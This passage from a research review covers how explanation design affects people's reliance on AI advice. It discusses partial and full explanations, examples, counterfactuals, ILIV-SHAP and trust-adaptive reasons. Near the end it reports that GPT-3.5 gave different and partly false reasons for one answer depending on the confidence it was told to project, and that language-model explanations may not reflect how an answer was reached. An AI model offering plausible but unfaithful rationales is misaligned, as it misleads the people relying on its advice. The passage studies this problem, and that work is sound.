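The extra information in a partial explanation could account for its whole improvement over no explanation, so that comparison can't show that the gap itself made people think. Comparing partial with full explanations isolates the effect of the gap. If withholding reasons had made people think enough to outweigh the lost information, partial explanations would have done better than full ones. They did worse, so on these tasks making the suggestion easy to check was more useful than making people fill in what was missing.

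Leaving out part of an explanation can hide an AI's mistake, as another invented example shows. Four routes lead from start to finish, with total lengths of 11, 13, 14 and 16, and the AI wrongly suggests the route of length 13 as the shortest. A full explanation lists all four totals, which makes the mistake obvious. A partial explanation might list only the suggested route and one other, chosen at random. In one case out of three, the other route is the one of length 11, and the mistake is still obvious. In the other two, the suggested route is shorter than the only alternative shown, so the explanation is true but supports the wrong answer. People then have to work out the lengths of the missing routes themselves to find the mistake.

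Corrections to a text can mislead people in the same way. Suppose someone has written "The new rules will effects everyone", and the AI suggests changing "effects" to "effect". A full explanation might say that a verb after "will" has no final s, and that the verb "effect" means to bring something about. The second reason shows that the suggestion is wrong, because rules do not bring everyone about, and the right verb is "affect". An explanation that gives only the first reason is correct and easy to check, but it doesn't help the person find the error.

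De Jong and colleagues suggest that partial explanations could be valuable where overreliance is dangerous, for example in medical diagnosis. Their results support this most strongly where the alternative is no explanation, although people who follow fewer wrong suggestions may also reject more good ones. Full explanations protected people better in both tasks, so a full explanation seems preferable when one is available and people have time to read it. Diagnosis also differs from finding a path through a graph, because a doctor can't check a diagnosis by adding up a few numbers. A partial explanation could still be better for a doctor who would not finish reading the full one, but this would need to be tested under time pressure.

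### Removing noise and withholding evidence

Both papers compare more explanation with less, but the researchers removed different things.

| | Lai and colleagues | De Jong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judging film reviews | Finding shortest paths; correcting text |
| What the reduced version lacked | Colour on words that people considered irrelevant | Parts of the explanation for a suggested solution |
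| Overreliance compared with the full explanation | Lower on random reviews, no significant change on a fixed set | Higher |
| Overreliance compared with no explanation | Not tested | Lower |

A word like "this" doesn't indicate whether a film review is positive, so readers can safely ignore it. Colouring it can only add weight to an answer that it doesn't support, and removing the colour makes the useful evidence easier to see. By contrast, the length of a rival route is part of what a person needs to check that the suggested route is the shortest. If the explanation omits that length, the person must work it out or go without.

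Cutting an explanation from ten items to five might remove five irrelevant words or five of the steps needed to check an answer, and you can't tell which from the number of items. A rule that shortens every explanation by the same amount will therefore remove noise in some cases and evidence in others. This may be one reason why Dinu et al. and Carton et al. found no effect when they varied only how much the AI displayed.

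The distinction is a plausible reading of the two results, but no experiment has confirmed it. The papers differ in their tasks, their displays and what the AI advised on, and the gain in Lai's study appeared on only one of two sets of reviews. A direct test would keep the task the same and vary only what the researchers remove. With film reviews, they could grey out the irrelevant words for one group and an equal number of relevant ones for another. If the distinction is right, people in the second group should follow more of the AI's mistakes than people who see all the highlights.

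Whether a detail is noise also depends on the reader. A loan officer who has seen a bank statement that contradicts the recorded savings needs the savings row, which the two-factor explanation leaves out. A relevance rule like Lai's would probably keep that row, since loan officers asked which factors matter would likely name savings. But it would keep the row whether or not the recorded figure was right, because the rule is based on what officers generally consider important rather than what this officer knows about this applicant.

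## 2023–2025: Feature lists compared with examples, rules and counterfactuals

A feature-importance explanation shows only how much each input affected the AI's answer, even when irrelevant words are greyed out. A loan officer may also want to know whether similar applicants repaid or what would have changed the advice. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers compared feature lists with several forms of explanation that address such questions.

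### One applicant, five forms

The table gives an example of each form of explanation, using the invented applicant whose risk of default the AI estimates at 41%. A contrastive explanation compares the AI's answer with another answer, ideally the one the person had in mind.

| Form | What the officer might see |
|---|---|
| Feature list | Debt payments +14 points, missed payments +11, income −2, and six more effects |
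| Examples | Two similar past applicants. The AI predicted that both would default. One did, and the other repaid in full. |
| Rule | If debt payments exceed 40% of income and the applicant missed a payment in the past year, the AI advises refusal in 96% of cases. The rule covers 7% of applications. |
| Counterfactual | The AI would have advised approval if debt payments were 35% of income. |
| Contrastive explanation | Many people would approve this loan because the applicant's oldest account is nine years old. The AI advises refusal because debt payments take up 46% of income. |

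Only the examples give evidence of whether the AI tends to be right about people like this applicant, because they include the actual outcomes. The 96% in the rule is how often the AI gives this answer to applicants who fit the rule, but it is easy to misread as how often the answer is correct. A counterfactual shows how close the AI came to giving the opposite advice, and it can also expose an odd reason for the advice. If the AI would have approved the same loan for furniture instead of a car, the officer might want to look at the file again.

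### Examples with known outcomes

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they made decisions with an AI. Most of them used machine learning often or were experts in it. Half predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and half read short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options.

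Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases with AI advice. The advice came with LIME feature explanations for eight cases and with examples for the other eight. The examples were the two most similar cases in the AI's training data, each shown with the AI's answer and the true answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 16 cases (62.5%). The shares below are calculated from the paper's counts of individual decisions.

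| Right decisions | Alone | With features | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, AI right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Income, AI wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Income, all cases | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| Biographies, AI right | 68% | 89% | 85% |
| Biographies, AI wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |
| Biographies, all cases | 60% | 64% | 71% |

With feature explanations, people did better on the cases the AI got right but much worse on those it got wrong. With examples, they kept most of the improvement and did almost no worse on the cases the AI got wrong, so they outperformed both the AI and people working alone. On the two-choice income task, discrimination was 4 points with features and 29 with examples. It was 14 points for people working alone, based on how often their answers happened to match the AI's.

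Each figure for wrong advice with an explanation comes from only 39 decisions by 13 people, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. When the advice was wrong, the loss with features was significant for biographies (p < 0.01) but not for income (p = 0.09). Nobody saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the answer itself may have caused much of that loss. The lack of an answer-only condition doesn't affect the comparison between features and examples, since everyone used both.

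Participants' comments as they worked suggest why the examples helped. Many became suspicious when they saw that the AI had been wrong about both similar cases. This happened in 23 of the 78 decisions with wrong advice and never when the advice was right. Participants decided correctly in 20 of those 23, compared with 14 of the other 55. A feature chart can also hint that the advice may be wrong, when the factors for and against an answer nearly balance, but only a few participants noticed.

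The feature explanations also interfered with people's own judgment. One participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less", and another scanned the coloured words instead of reading the biography. In ten biography cases, people who had been right on their own switched to the AI's wrong answer. In four of these cases, they followed the AI even though they disagreed with its explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless.

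Eleven participants preferred features and ten preferred examples. Of the eleven who preferred features, seven had made better decisions with examples.

### Examples without outcomes

The advantage of examples disappeared in a larger experiment that left out the true answers. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), 274 people tried to identify the species of birds in 12 photographs, with a reference picture of each species. Participants gave an answer, saw the advice of an AI that was right on seven of the 12, and could then change their answer.

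One group saw only the AI's answer. A second also saw the parts of the photograph that SHAP scored as most influential, and a third saw the two most similar photographs from the training data. A fourth group saw those two photographs with the influential parts highlighted.

| | Answer only | Features | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right | 41% | 33% | 49% | 50% |
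| Gave up a right first answer when the AI was wrong | 11% | 16% | 21% | 27% |
| Final accuracy | 67% | 66% | 65% | 63% |

People who saw examples, with or without highlights, accepted significantly more correct advice than people who saw features alone. They also gave up significantly more right answers than people who saw no explanation. The gap between the first two rows, a rough measure of how well people judged the advice, was 30 points with the answer only, 17 with features, 28 with examples and 23 with both. Examples therefore mainly produced deference. (The researchers entered 50% for participants who had no cases of a given kind, which makes all these gaps somewhat smaller.)

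Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that combining features and examples was better than either alone. They had hoped highlights would make the examples easier to use, but suspect the combination gave people too much to look at. The highlights also mostly repeated what the examples showed.

They had left out the species names so that examples would carry no more information than features. This removed the clue that had warned Chen's participants. When an AI mistakes one bird for another, the photographs it finds most similar may well show the wrong species. Without names, those photographs look like good evidence for the AI's answer, so the examples made its mistakes easier to accept. In a second task, people predicted the AI's answers from the explanations alone. When the AI was wrong and the explanation matched its answer well, people guessed that answer more often from examples than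 from features, by about 34 points.

### Rules and counterfactuals for loans

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested four forms of explanation on the same loan applications. They divided 288 people, who on average reported little experience of approving loans, into six groups. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's answer, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. The other four also saw one type of explanation each: a SHAP chart, three similar past applications, a rule, or three counterfactual versions of the application. After eight practice cases with feedback, everyone decided on eight more, of which the AI got five right.

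No form of explanation improved accuracy at the strict significance threshold the researchers had set in advance (p < 0.01). Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015), followed by feature charts (p = 0.035). Examples and rules had no clear effect. The examples showed what the AI had predicted for similar applicants but not whether it had been right.

In a follow-up analysis, the effect of counterfactuals depended on whether the AI's advice was right. Cau and Spano emphasise that people relied on the AI more when it was right. But if their regression used wrong advice as its baseline, as is common, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 2.4 when the advice was wrong and hardly changed them when it was right. People would then have become better at telling right advice from wrong. This result rests on only three cases with wrong advice, though, and the researchers looked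 for it after seeing their main results.

Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature charts. As in the nutrition experiment with ingredient lists, their ratings would have been a poor guide to which explanation to use.

### Confidence mattered more than the form of explanation

The AI's displayed confidence had a much larger effect on people's decisions. Averaged over the cases, people followed the AI 84% of the time when it was confident and 61% when it was not. The researchers had set up the cases so that the AI was right on two of the four confident answers and three of the four unsure ones, so its confidence was not a good reason to follow it here.

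| | AI confident | AI unsure | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct advice | 88% | 57% | 69% |
| Overreliance | 79% | 72% | 77% |

Discrimination was about −7 points, so people followed wrong advice more often than correct advice. They made the right decision 52% of the time, while copying the AI would have been right 62.5% of the time. This shows that misleading confidence can lead people to follow wrong advice, but with so few cases it is little evidence of how they would do with an ordinary mix of applications.

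A second paper, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), combined data from 146 people in this experiment with data from 96 people who had screened job applicants. It compared feature charts for the individual case with explanations of how the model works more generally, and it counted rules as general explanations. When the AI was right, its confidence again had the largest effect, but feature charts also helped. The regression implies that the charts raised agreement with correct advice from about 49% to 59% when the AI was unsure, and from 73% to 81% when it was confident.

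Cau and Spano analysed wrong advice only in cases where the AI was unsure, which left 133 decisions. Feature charts seemed to reduce overreliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking and increase it among those who do. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.041) and the reverse of what one might expect from earlier work on cognitive forcing. The analysis left out the AI's confident mistakes, so it can't show whether feature charts made people better at telling good advice from bad. Much of the data comes from the first loan study, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

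### Counterfactuals in stroke rehabilitation

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) found a clearer benefit with far fewer people. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink, and scored how well the survivors moved. An AI suggested a score. In one version, a chart showed the three most important features, such as how far the elbow bent, for the patient's affected and unaffected sides. In the paper's illustration, the counterfactual version kept this chart and added sentences on how the measurements would have to change for the AI to give a different score.

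Counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21% compared with the chart. Wrong advice still left people with lower F1 scores than when they had worked alone. The F1 score reflects both missed problems and false alarms.

| Loss in F1 score (points) when the AI was wrong | Feature chart | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Laypeople | 18.0 | 14.0 |

Part of the benefit may come from general distrust of the AI. Participants gave it a trust score of 74 out of 100 with the chart and 45 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew note that the lower score was closer to the AI's actual performance, since the AI was right on only three of eight cases. But any display that made people doubt the AI would have seemed helpful when the AI was wrong this often. If the AI had been right on seven of eight cases, the same doubt might have made people less accurate.

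*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) later found the opposite effect on reliance. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values, such as debt payments between 20% and 35% of income, made people rely on the AI more than they did without an explanation. Counterfactuals with a single value had no significant effect, and the increase from ranges disappeared when the researchers hid key features of the case from participants. Neither this increase nor the lower trust in the stroke study shows whether counterfactuals help people judge the AI's advice.

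### Addressing the answer a person would have given

A standard explanation lists the reasons for the AI's answer, including many that the person already accepts. A doctor who was about to prescribe a different drug wants to know why the AI's choice is better than hers. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that tries to guess the person's choice and explain only how the AI's choice differs from it. Unlike most researchers, they also measured whether people became better at the task themselves. An earlier study by Gajos and Mamykina had found that AI recommendations with explanations did not improve people's skill, even when the explanations contained facts they could have learned from.

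The task was to choose the best exercise for a fictional person. One of them, Natalie, is 62, does little exercise, likes indoor group activities and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system worked in four steps:

1. The AI picked the best exercise, here pilates.
2. A second model, trained on earlier participants' choices, predicted what most people would pick, here resistance training.
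3. The system compared the two on intensity, goals and preferences, and kept only the points on which they differed.
4. A language model turned those points into a short text.

The standard explanation was that pilates suited Natalie's fitness, her goals and her preference for indoor groups. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. It left out the indoor setting, which didn't distinguish the two choices.

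The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. One group had no AI, and another saw standard explanations. The other three saw contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's answer with the choice the participant was predicted to make, a random exercise, or the choice the participant had already made.

People who saw comparisons with their own predicted choice improved their own skill significantly more than people who saw standard explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. They also improved more than people who saw random comparisons, but only marginally significantly. Asking people to choose first made no significant difference to learning or accuracy, but participants felt less competent and less independent when the AI responded to a choice they had already made. Predicting the choice therefore seems to work about as well as asking for it, at least for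 a task where many people make the same mistake.

Buçinca and colleagues measured learning only over a short period. Better skill at the task should eventually help people catch an AI's mistakes. But an explanation of why the AI's choice is better than theirs could also lead them to abandon a right answer, even if it improves their skill.

### Brevity, information or comparison

Brevity explains little of the benefit in these experiments. Chen's examples were two complete profiles or biographies, and the counterfactuals for loans were three complete applications. In the stroke study, the better version was longer. The rules were among the shortest explanations in the loan study and had no clear effect on accuracy. Contrastive explanations were shorter than standard ones, but they also named a rival answer, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. The random comparisons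 had the same format, and people seem to have learned less from them, which suggests that the choice of comparison matters as well as the length.

There is better evidence that the kind of information matters. Examples helped when they showed where the AI had been wrong before, and mostly increased deference when they didn't. But Chen's and Casolin's studies also differed in their tasks and participants, which may explain some of the difference. The loan study is a closer comparison because it showed similar applications and counterfactual ones in almost identical tables, with the differences highlighted. Only the counterfactuals came close to improving accuracy.

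Explanations that compare answers may help too, but the evidence is mixed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people relied less on wrong advice when they saw reasons for alternatives to the AI's answer. In Bansal's experiment, people agreed with an unsure AI less often when they saw reasons for two answers, but their decisions weren't significantly more accurate. A comparison probably helps most when it supplies a fact the person lacked, such as what pilates does for flexibility, rather than restating what they can already see.

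A lender that wanted to show its officers how similar cases turned out would have repayment records only for the loans it had approved. The examples could therefore reveal applicants whom the AI had wrongly rated as safe, but they would include few whom it had wrongly recommended refusing.

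## 2025–2026: Choosing factors by what they add to a person's judgment

In the loan applicant's feature-importance table, debt payments have the largest effect, at 14 points. But an officer who already refuses everyone with payments that high learns little from seeing them highlighted. If she never looks at the age of an applicant's oldest account, she might learn more from seeing that highlighted, although it is at the bottom of the table with an effect of only 3 points.

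*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes emphasising the factors that could improve a decision beyond what the person already uses. Lai and colleagues tested nearly the opposite rule on film reviews, keeping the words people already considered relevant.

### What a piece of information is worth

The proposal rests on a way of pricing information. Let R(V) be the highest average payoff that anyone could earn by deciding on the basis of information V:

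R(V) = E[ max over d of E( S(d, ω) | V ) ],

where S(d, ω) is the payoff of decision d when the true state of the world is ω. An ideal decision-maker works out how likely each state is given V and picks the decision with the best expected payoff. R(V) is the average result over all cases. For a person whose decisions are D, the value of V is

R(D and V) − R(D).

The person's decisions count as information here. R(D) is what an ideal decision-maker could earn by seeing only the person's decision in each case and knowing from past records how such decisions relate to outcomes. Guo and colleagues reason that any information a person uses should eventually show up in how their decisions vary.

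They illustrate the terms with an umbrella. Getting caught in the rain without one costs 100 points, and carrying one on a dry day costs 50. The other two outcomes cost nothing, so it pays to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one in three. Suppose that 100 days look like this (the numbers of days are invented):

| Sky | Air pressure | Rainy days | Dry days |
|---|---|---|---|
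| Cloudy | Falling | 21 | 4 |
| Cloudy | Steady | 3 | 12 |
| Clear | Falling | 2 | 20 |
| Clear | Steady | 4 | 34 |

A woman takes her umbrella whenever the sky is cloudy and ignores the barometer. She loses 800 points by carrying it on 16 dry days and 600 by getting wet on 6 clear days. She averages −14 points a day. An ideal decision-maker who saw only her decisions could do no better, so R(D) = −14.

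Telling this decision-maker about the clouds adds nothing, because her decision already reveals them. The barometer changes the best decision on the 15 cloudy days with steady pressure. Leaving the umbrella at home on those days loses 300 points, compared with 600 for carrying it. Her average rises from −14 to −11, so air pressure is worth 3 points a day to her.

| Information | Value to someone who knows nothing about the day | Value given her decisions |
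|---|---|---|
| Cloudiness | 16 points | 0 points |
| Air pressure | 11 points | 3 points |

Cloudiness is the better clue to the weather, but a display designed for this woman should emphasise air pressure.

A value of zero doesn't always mean that a person has nothing to learn, because the formula identifies information that people leave out but not information that they use wrongly. If she misunderstood the sky and took her umbrella only on clear days, she would average −51 points. An ideal decision-maker who knew about this habit could do the opposite of what she did and still earn −14. The formula would again give cloudiness no value, even though she badly needs to learn what clouds mean.

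To estimate these values from real data, researchers train one model to predict outcomes from people's decisions alone and another from the decisions plus the extra information. They then compare the payoffs that the two models' predictions would earn. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to an experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes. Of seven video features, a flickering face added the most value to people's decisions and the least to the AI's. People were evidently making poor use of a cue that the AI used well. Seeing the AI's answer only partly closed the gap, so the researchers suggested that explanations could direct people's attention to such features.

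The formula can also measure the value of an AI's advice as a whole. Guo and colleagues applied it to existing data from 1,088 people on four tasks. By this measure, the advice added the most to people's own judgments on a task about art, where their errors also fell most. But the income task, based on census data, ranked third by value and last by improvement, so the two are only loosely related.

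### How ILIV-SHAP differs from SHAP

ILIV-SHAP applies the same idea to the features behind a single prediction. (ILIV stands for instance-level agent-complementary information value.) Like SHAP, it adds the features in different orders and averages the changes, but it measures a different change. Let g(A) be the AI's expected prediction when only the features in group A are known. SHAP credits feature i with the average of

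g(A and i) − g(A).

ILIV-SHAP credits it with the average of

v(g(A and i)) − v(g(A)),

where v is the payoff that an ideal decision-maker would gain in cases like this one by acting on that partial prediction together with the person's decision. A feature can move the prediction a long way and still get no credit if the person's decision already reflects it.

On a cloudy day with steady pressure, an AI using the 100-day record would put the chance of rain at 20%, compared with 30% on an average day. SHAP divides this difference into +18 percentage points for the clouds and −28 for the pressure. The woman has taken her umbrella. On such days she loses 40 points on average by taking it and would lose 20 by leaving it. A simplified version of ILIV-SHAP, in which the ideal decision-maker learns the features themselves instead of partial predictions, credits the whole 20-point gain from leaving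 the umbrella to the steady pressure and none to the clouds. On a cloudy day with falling pressure, it credits neither feature, because taking the umbrella is already the best decision.

A designer could therefore highlight the barometer on days when it should change the user's mind and highlight nothing on other days. The credits measure payoff and don't show whether a feature made rain more or less likely, so they can supplement a SHAP table but can't replace it.

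### Highlighting what people could not see in house prices

Guo and colleagues tested ILIV-SHAP with 421 people in the United States, who estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa. Participants first priced all the houses alone, using a table of six features. They then saw an AI's estimate for each house and could revise their own. Accurate estimates earned a bonus.

The researchers gave the AI an advantage by relabelling two of the features, the year of remodelling and a rating of the materials and finish, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changing their scales, so participants couldn't tell what the numbers meant. One AI used all six features, while the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data to make the two equally accurate, and both had an average error of about 14.4% of the sale price.

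According to the value formula, adding the six-feature AI's estimates to people's own guesses could reduce an ideal decision-maker's average error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points for the four-feature AI's estimates.

Participants saw no explanation, a SHAP table, or a SHAP table with some rows highlighted. The researchers ranked the features by ILIV-SHAP and highlighted those worth at least 25 cents of a participant's bonus. They added a note that the model got a significant amount of "human-complementary information" from these features. They calculated the values using unaided guesses collected beforehand from other people.

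The table shows how much the average error fell from people's first estimates to their second, in percentage points of the sale price, with 95% intervals.

| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-feature AI | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) |
| Four-feature AI | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |

With the six-feature AI, highlights improved people's estimates by about one point more than SHAP alone (p = 0.002) or no explanation (p = 0.01). SHAP alone had no effect with either AI. With the four-feature AI, the highlights appear to have done harm, since people who saw them improved by about one point less than people who saw no explanation. Averaged over both AIs, the error fell by 6.0 to 6.2 points in every condition.

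The highlights therefore helped only when the AI had information that participants lacked. With the four-feature AI, the highlights could only mark facts that participants could already read and use, and may have led them to give those facts too much weight. The researchers had predicted that highlights would work best with the six-feature AI and had preregistered their plan, which makes the positive result more credible. But their significance tests treat each person's 12 estimates as independent, which probably overstates the certainty of that result.

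The value formula itself was less accurate. It predicted that people would improve more with the six-feature AI, but without explanations they improved slightly more with the four-feature AI, and the overall difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.555). With each AI, people also improved by more than the value the formula gave it, probably because seeing a sensible price corrected habitual mistakes in their guesses. R(D) assumes an ideal decision-maker who has already corrected those mistakes.

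The experiment tested emphasis, not brevity, because participants saw the highlighted rows within a complete SHAP table and never saw the key factors alone. The highlighted version also changed the order of the rows and added the note, and no group saw random highlights, so any of these differences could have contributed to the result.

The advantage was also artificial, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment disguised two columns of the file, which a bank would not do. A designer there would have to learn from the officers' past decisions which facts they neglect.

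It is also unclear whether people became better judges of the AI's advice. The researchers measured the size of errors but did not report overreliance, such as how people responded when the AI's price was badly wrong. A highlight on "Feature Y" gives a participant nothing to check and only suggests that the AI has a reason she can't see, so it is sensible for her to give its price more weight. Still, there is some evidence that people did not simply copy the AI. With the six-feature AI, people who saw highlights did not end up closer to the AI's price than the other groups, while those who saw SHAP alone tended to move closer to it.

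### Why an explanation can help at all

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, used the same mathematics to ask when any explanation could be useful. A program calculates an explanation from the facts of the case and the AI's answer, so the explanation contains nothing that isn't already in them. For an ideal decision-maker,

R(case, answer and explanation) = R(case and answer).

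If explanations help, it is because people can't extract everything from the case by themselves. A loan officer could in principle learn from thousands of old files how account age relates to default, but in practice she needs someone to point it out.

The paper recommends two calculations before anyone runs an experiment on explanations. The first is how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with the facts of each case than with only the overall averages. If that gain is small, no explanation can help much. The second is how much of the gain people miss when they decide without explanations, which requires a pilot study. The experiment then measures how much of the missing gain people achieve with explanations.

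Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied these calculations to two earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, people's unaided decisions contained only about a fifth of the useful information in the reviews, which left plenty of room to improve. Highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 points and examples by 8. In Bansal's study of product reviews, the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions lacked, and their effects ranged from −2 points to +1. The researchers argue that their calculations would have predicted this disappointing result, though they did the calculations after the results were known.

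Lai and Tan also showed one group randomly highlighted words, and that group's accuracy rose by 7 points. Random highlights can't help anyone recognise a fake review. But the AI was right 87% of the time, so by the accuracy formula people would gain 7 points if they agreed with it about 9.5 points more often, whether it was right or wrong. Much of the benefit of the real highlights may therefore have come from people deferring to the AI.

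The paper also disputes Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer. A note that the AI is often unreliable doesn't let a doctor verify its answer, but it could prompt her to rely more on her own observations of the patient.

In a further test, the researchers varied the number of features in an explanation. A language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for human judges. It read short descriptions of one to five patterns in a small language model's internal activity and judged whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. An ideal decision-maker would have gained nothing from more than three patterns, but the simulated judge's accuracy rose by 2 points with three patterns, 3 with four and 4 with five. If people resemble this judge, an explanation cut to the minimum that is logically sufficient could be too short for them, though this has not yet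 been tested on people.

### Choosing reasons by their likely effect

A system can also choose reasons by predicting how people will react to them. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied two tasks, predicting people's incomes and predicting whether defendants would reoffend. A conventional prediction model gave the advice, and it was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 then wrote a short analysis of each feature, such as how ten years of education might affect a person's income. GPT-4 had no access to the model's workings, so its analyses offered plausible reasons for the prediction, not an account of how the model reached it.

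In the first study, 134 people predicted incomes and 150 predicted reoffending. Some saw no analysis, some saw analyses of all seven or eight features at once, and others saw them one at a time in random order. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, overreliance or underreliance on either task.

Li and colleagues then built a system that selects the analyses for each case:

1. It predicts what the person would answer alone and combines this with the AI's answer to get a target answer, which is usually more accurate than either.
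2. A model trained on the first study's participants estimates how each analysis would change the person's chance of choosing the target answer.
3. The system shows the most helpful analysis, notes whether the person agrees with it, and chooses the next. It stops when no further analysis is likely to help.

The second study had 447 participants for the income task and 397 for the reoffending task. On both tasks, those who saw selected analyses overrelied on the AI significantly less than every other group with AI advice, and their underreliance did not rise significantly, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. On the income task, but not the reoffending task, they were also significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer.

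The selection also made the explanations shorter. Participants saw an average of 3.0 analyses per income case, compared with 4.9 when analyses were ordered randomly or by LIME importance. For reoffending, the averages were 2.5 with selection, 4.7 in random order and 3.7 in LIME order. To test whether brevity explained the benefit, the researchers ran a follow-up in which all three groups saw about the same number of analyses, with 50 people per group on each task. The selected analyses still led to significantly higher accuracy than random ones or those with the largest LIME weights. This is some of the most direct evidence that the choice of reasons matters more than their number.

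The system mostly chose evidence for its own target answer. When the target matched the AI's income prediction, 64% of the analyses supported that prediction, compared with 11% when it didn't. To make participants doubt a prediction of high income, for example, the system often pointed out that the person was young or divorced. Participants may have weighed these reasons carefully, or they may have noticed that nearly all of them favoured the same answer and chosen it. No group saw the target answer without the reasons, so the experiment can't show whether the reasons contributed anything beyond a second, more accurate opinion. Li and colleagues warn that someone with a different target could use the same method to push judges towards harsher decisions about particular groups.

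### Matching the reasons to a person's trust

The experiments in *Adjust for Trust* did not need a model of how people react to each reason. Participants worked through 30 problems with an AI. For each one, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed fictional patients from lists of symptoms.

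Trust strongly affected what people did when they disagreed with the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore showed a few sentences supporting the AI's answer only when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong only when trust was above 8. They tested this with laypeople using a well-calibrated AI, laypeople using an overconfident AI, and doctors. The table gives the range of improvements over showing no reasons, counting only cases where trust was low or high and the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

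| | Supporting reasons at low trust | Opposing reasons at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error that the reasons were meant to reduce | Underreliance down 13–31% | Overreliance down 10–23% |
| Underreliance and overreliance added together | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final answers | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

Showing the same kind of reasons all the time worked less well. Always showing supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate overall. When laypeople using the overconfident AI had high trust, always showing opposing reasons left them worse off than showing none.

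The researchers repeated the science questions with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, as the adviser. At moments of low or high trust, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8% when the model adapted its reasons. Underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. The sum of the two rates across all these moments fell from 83.5% to 68.2%, so discrimination, which is 100% minus this sum, rose from about 16 points to 32. People got better at deciding when to switch to the AI's answer, even though the system chose its reasons without knowing whether that answer was right.

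Each condition had only 20 to 30 people, and participants who often reported extreme trust counted more heavily in the results. The reasons may also have changed who lost trust later, which would make the low-trust moments in different groups less comparable. Participants who saw supporting reasons also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so some of the benefit may have come from the pause. In a separate experiment, a forced 10-second pause when trust was high reduced overreliance even though participants saw no reasons.

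Outside an experiment, people rarely learn the right answer or rate their trust after every decision. The researchers tried to estimate trust from each person's past decisions and the AI's mistakes, but no method had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting either low or high trust. For now, a system that adapts in this way would have to keep asking people how much they trust it.

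## 2024–2026: Length and fluency in language-model explanations

SHAP and LIME explain a model's output by measuring how it changes when the inputs change, though both can be inaccurate. A language model's explanation is more text from the model, usually an argument that the answer is right, and it need not describe how the model reached that answer. A language model that advised refusing the loan might write that debt payments of 46% of income leave little room for another instalment. This is a sensible reason to refuse, but it doesn't show that the debt payments affected the advice.

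Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the model's actual calculation, plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and useful if it helps them reach their goal, such as making a more accurate decision. Language models can write plausible text in support of almost any answer, so a reader learns little from how reasonable an explanation sounds.

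### Reasons made to fit the answer

A language model can give different reasons for the same answer depending on how confident it is asked to sound. In an example from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity as what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. In separate requests, the researchers asked it to explain this answer while sounding sure, somewhat sure or unsure. In the confident version, it said that the carts now move together. In the unsure version, it said that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. A shorter confident version relied on the false claim that collisions conserve velocity.

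Many users nevertheless read such text as an account of the model's reasoning. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. Nine thought its responses described, at least to some extent, how it had arrived at its answers. Some thought so because the responses showed step-by-step working, others because they included links to sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models rejected the idea.

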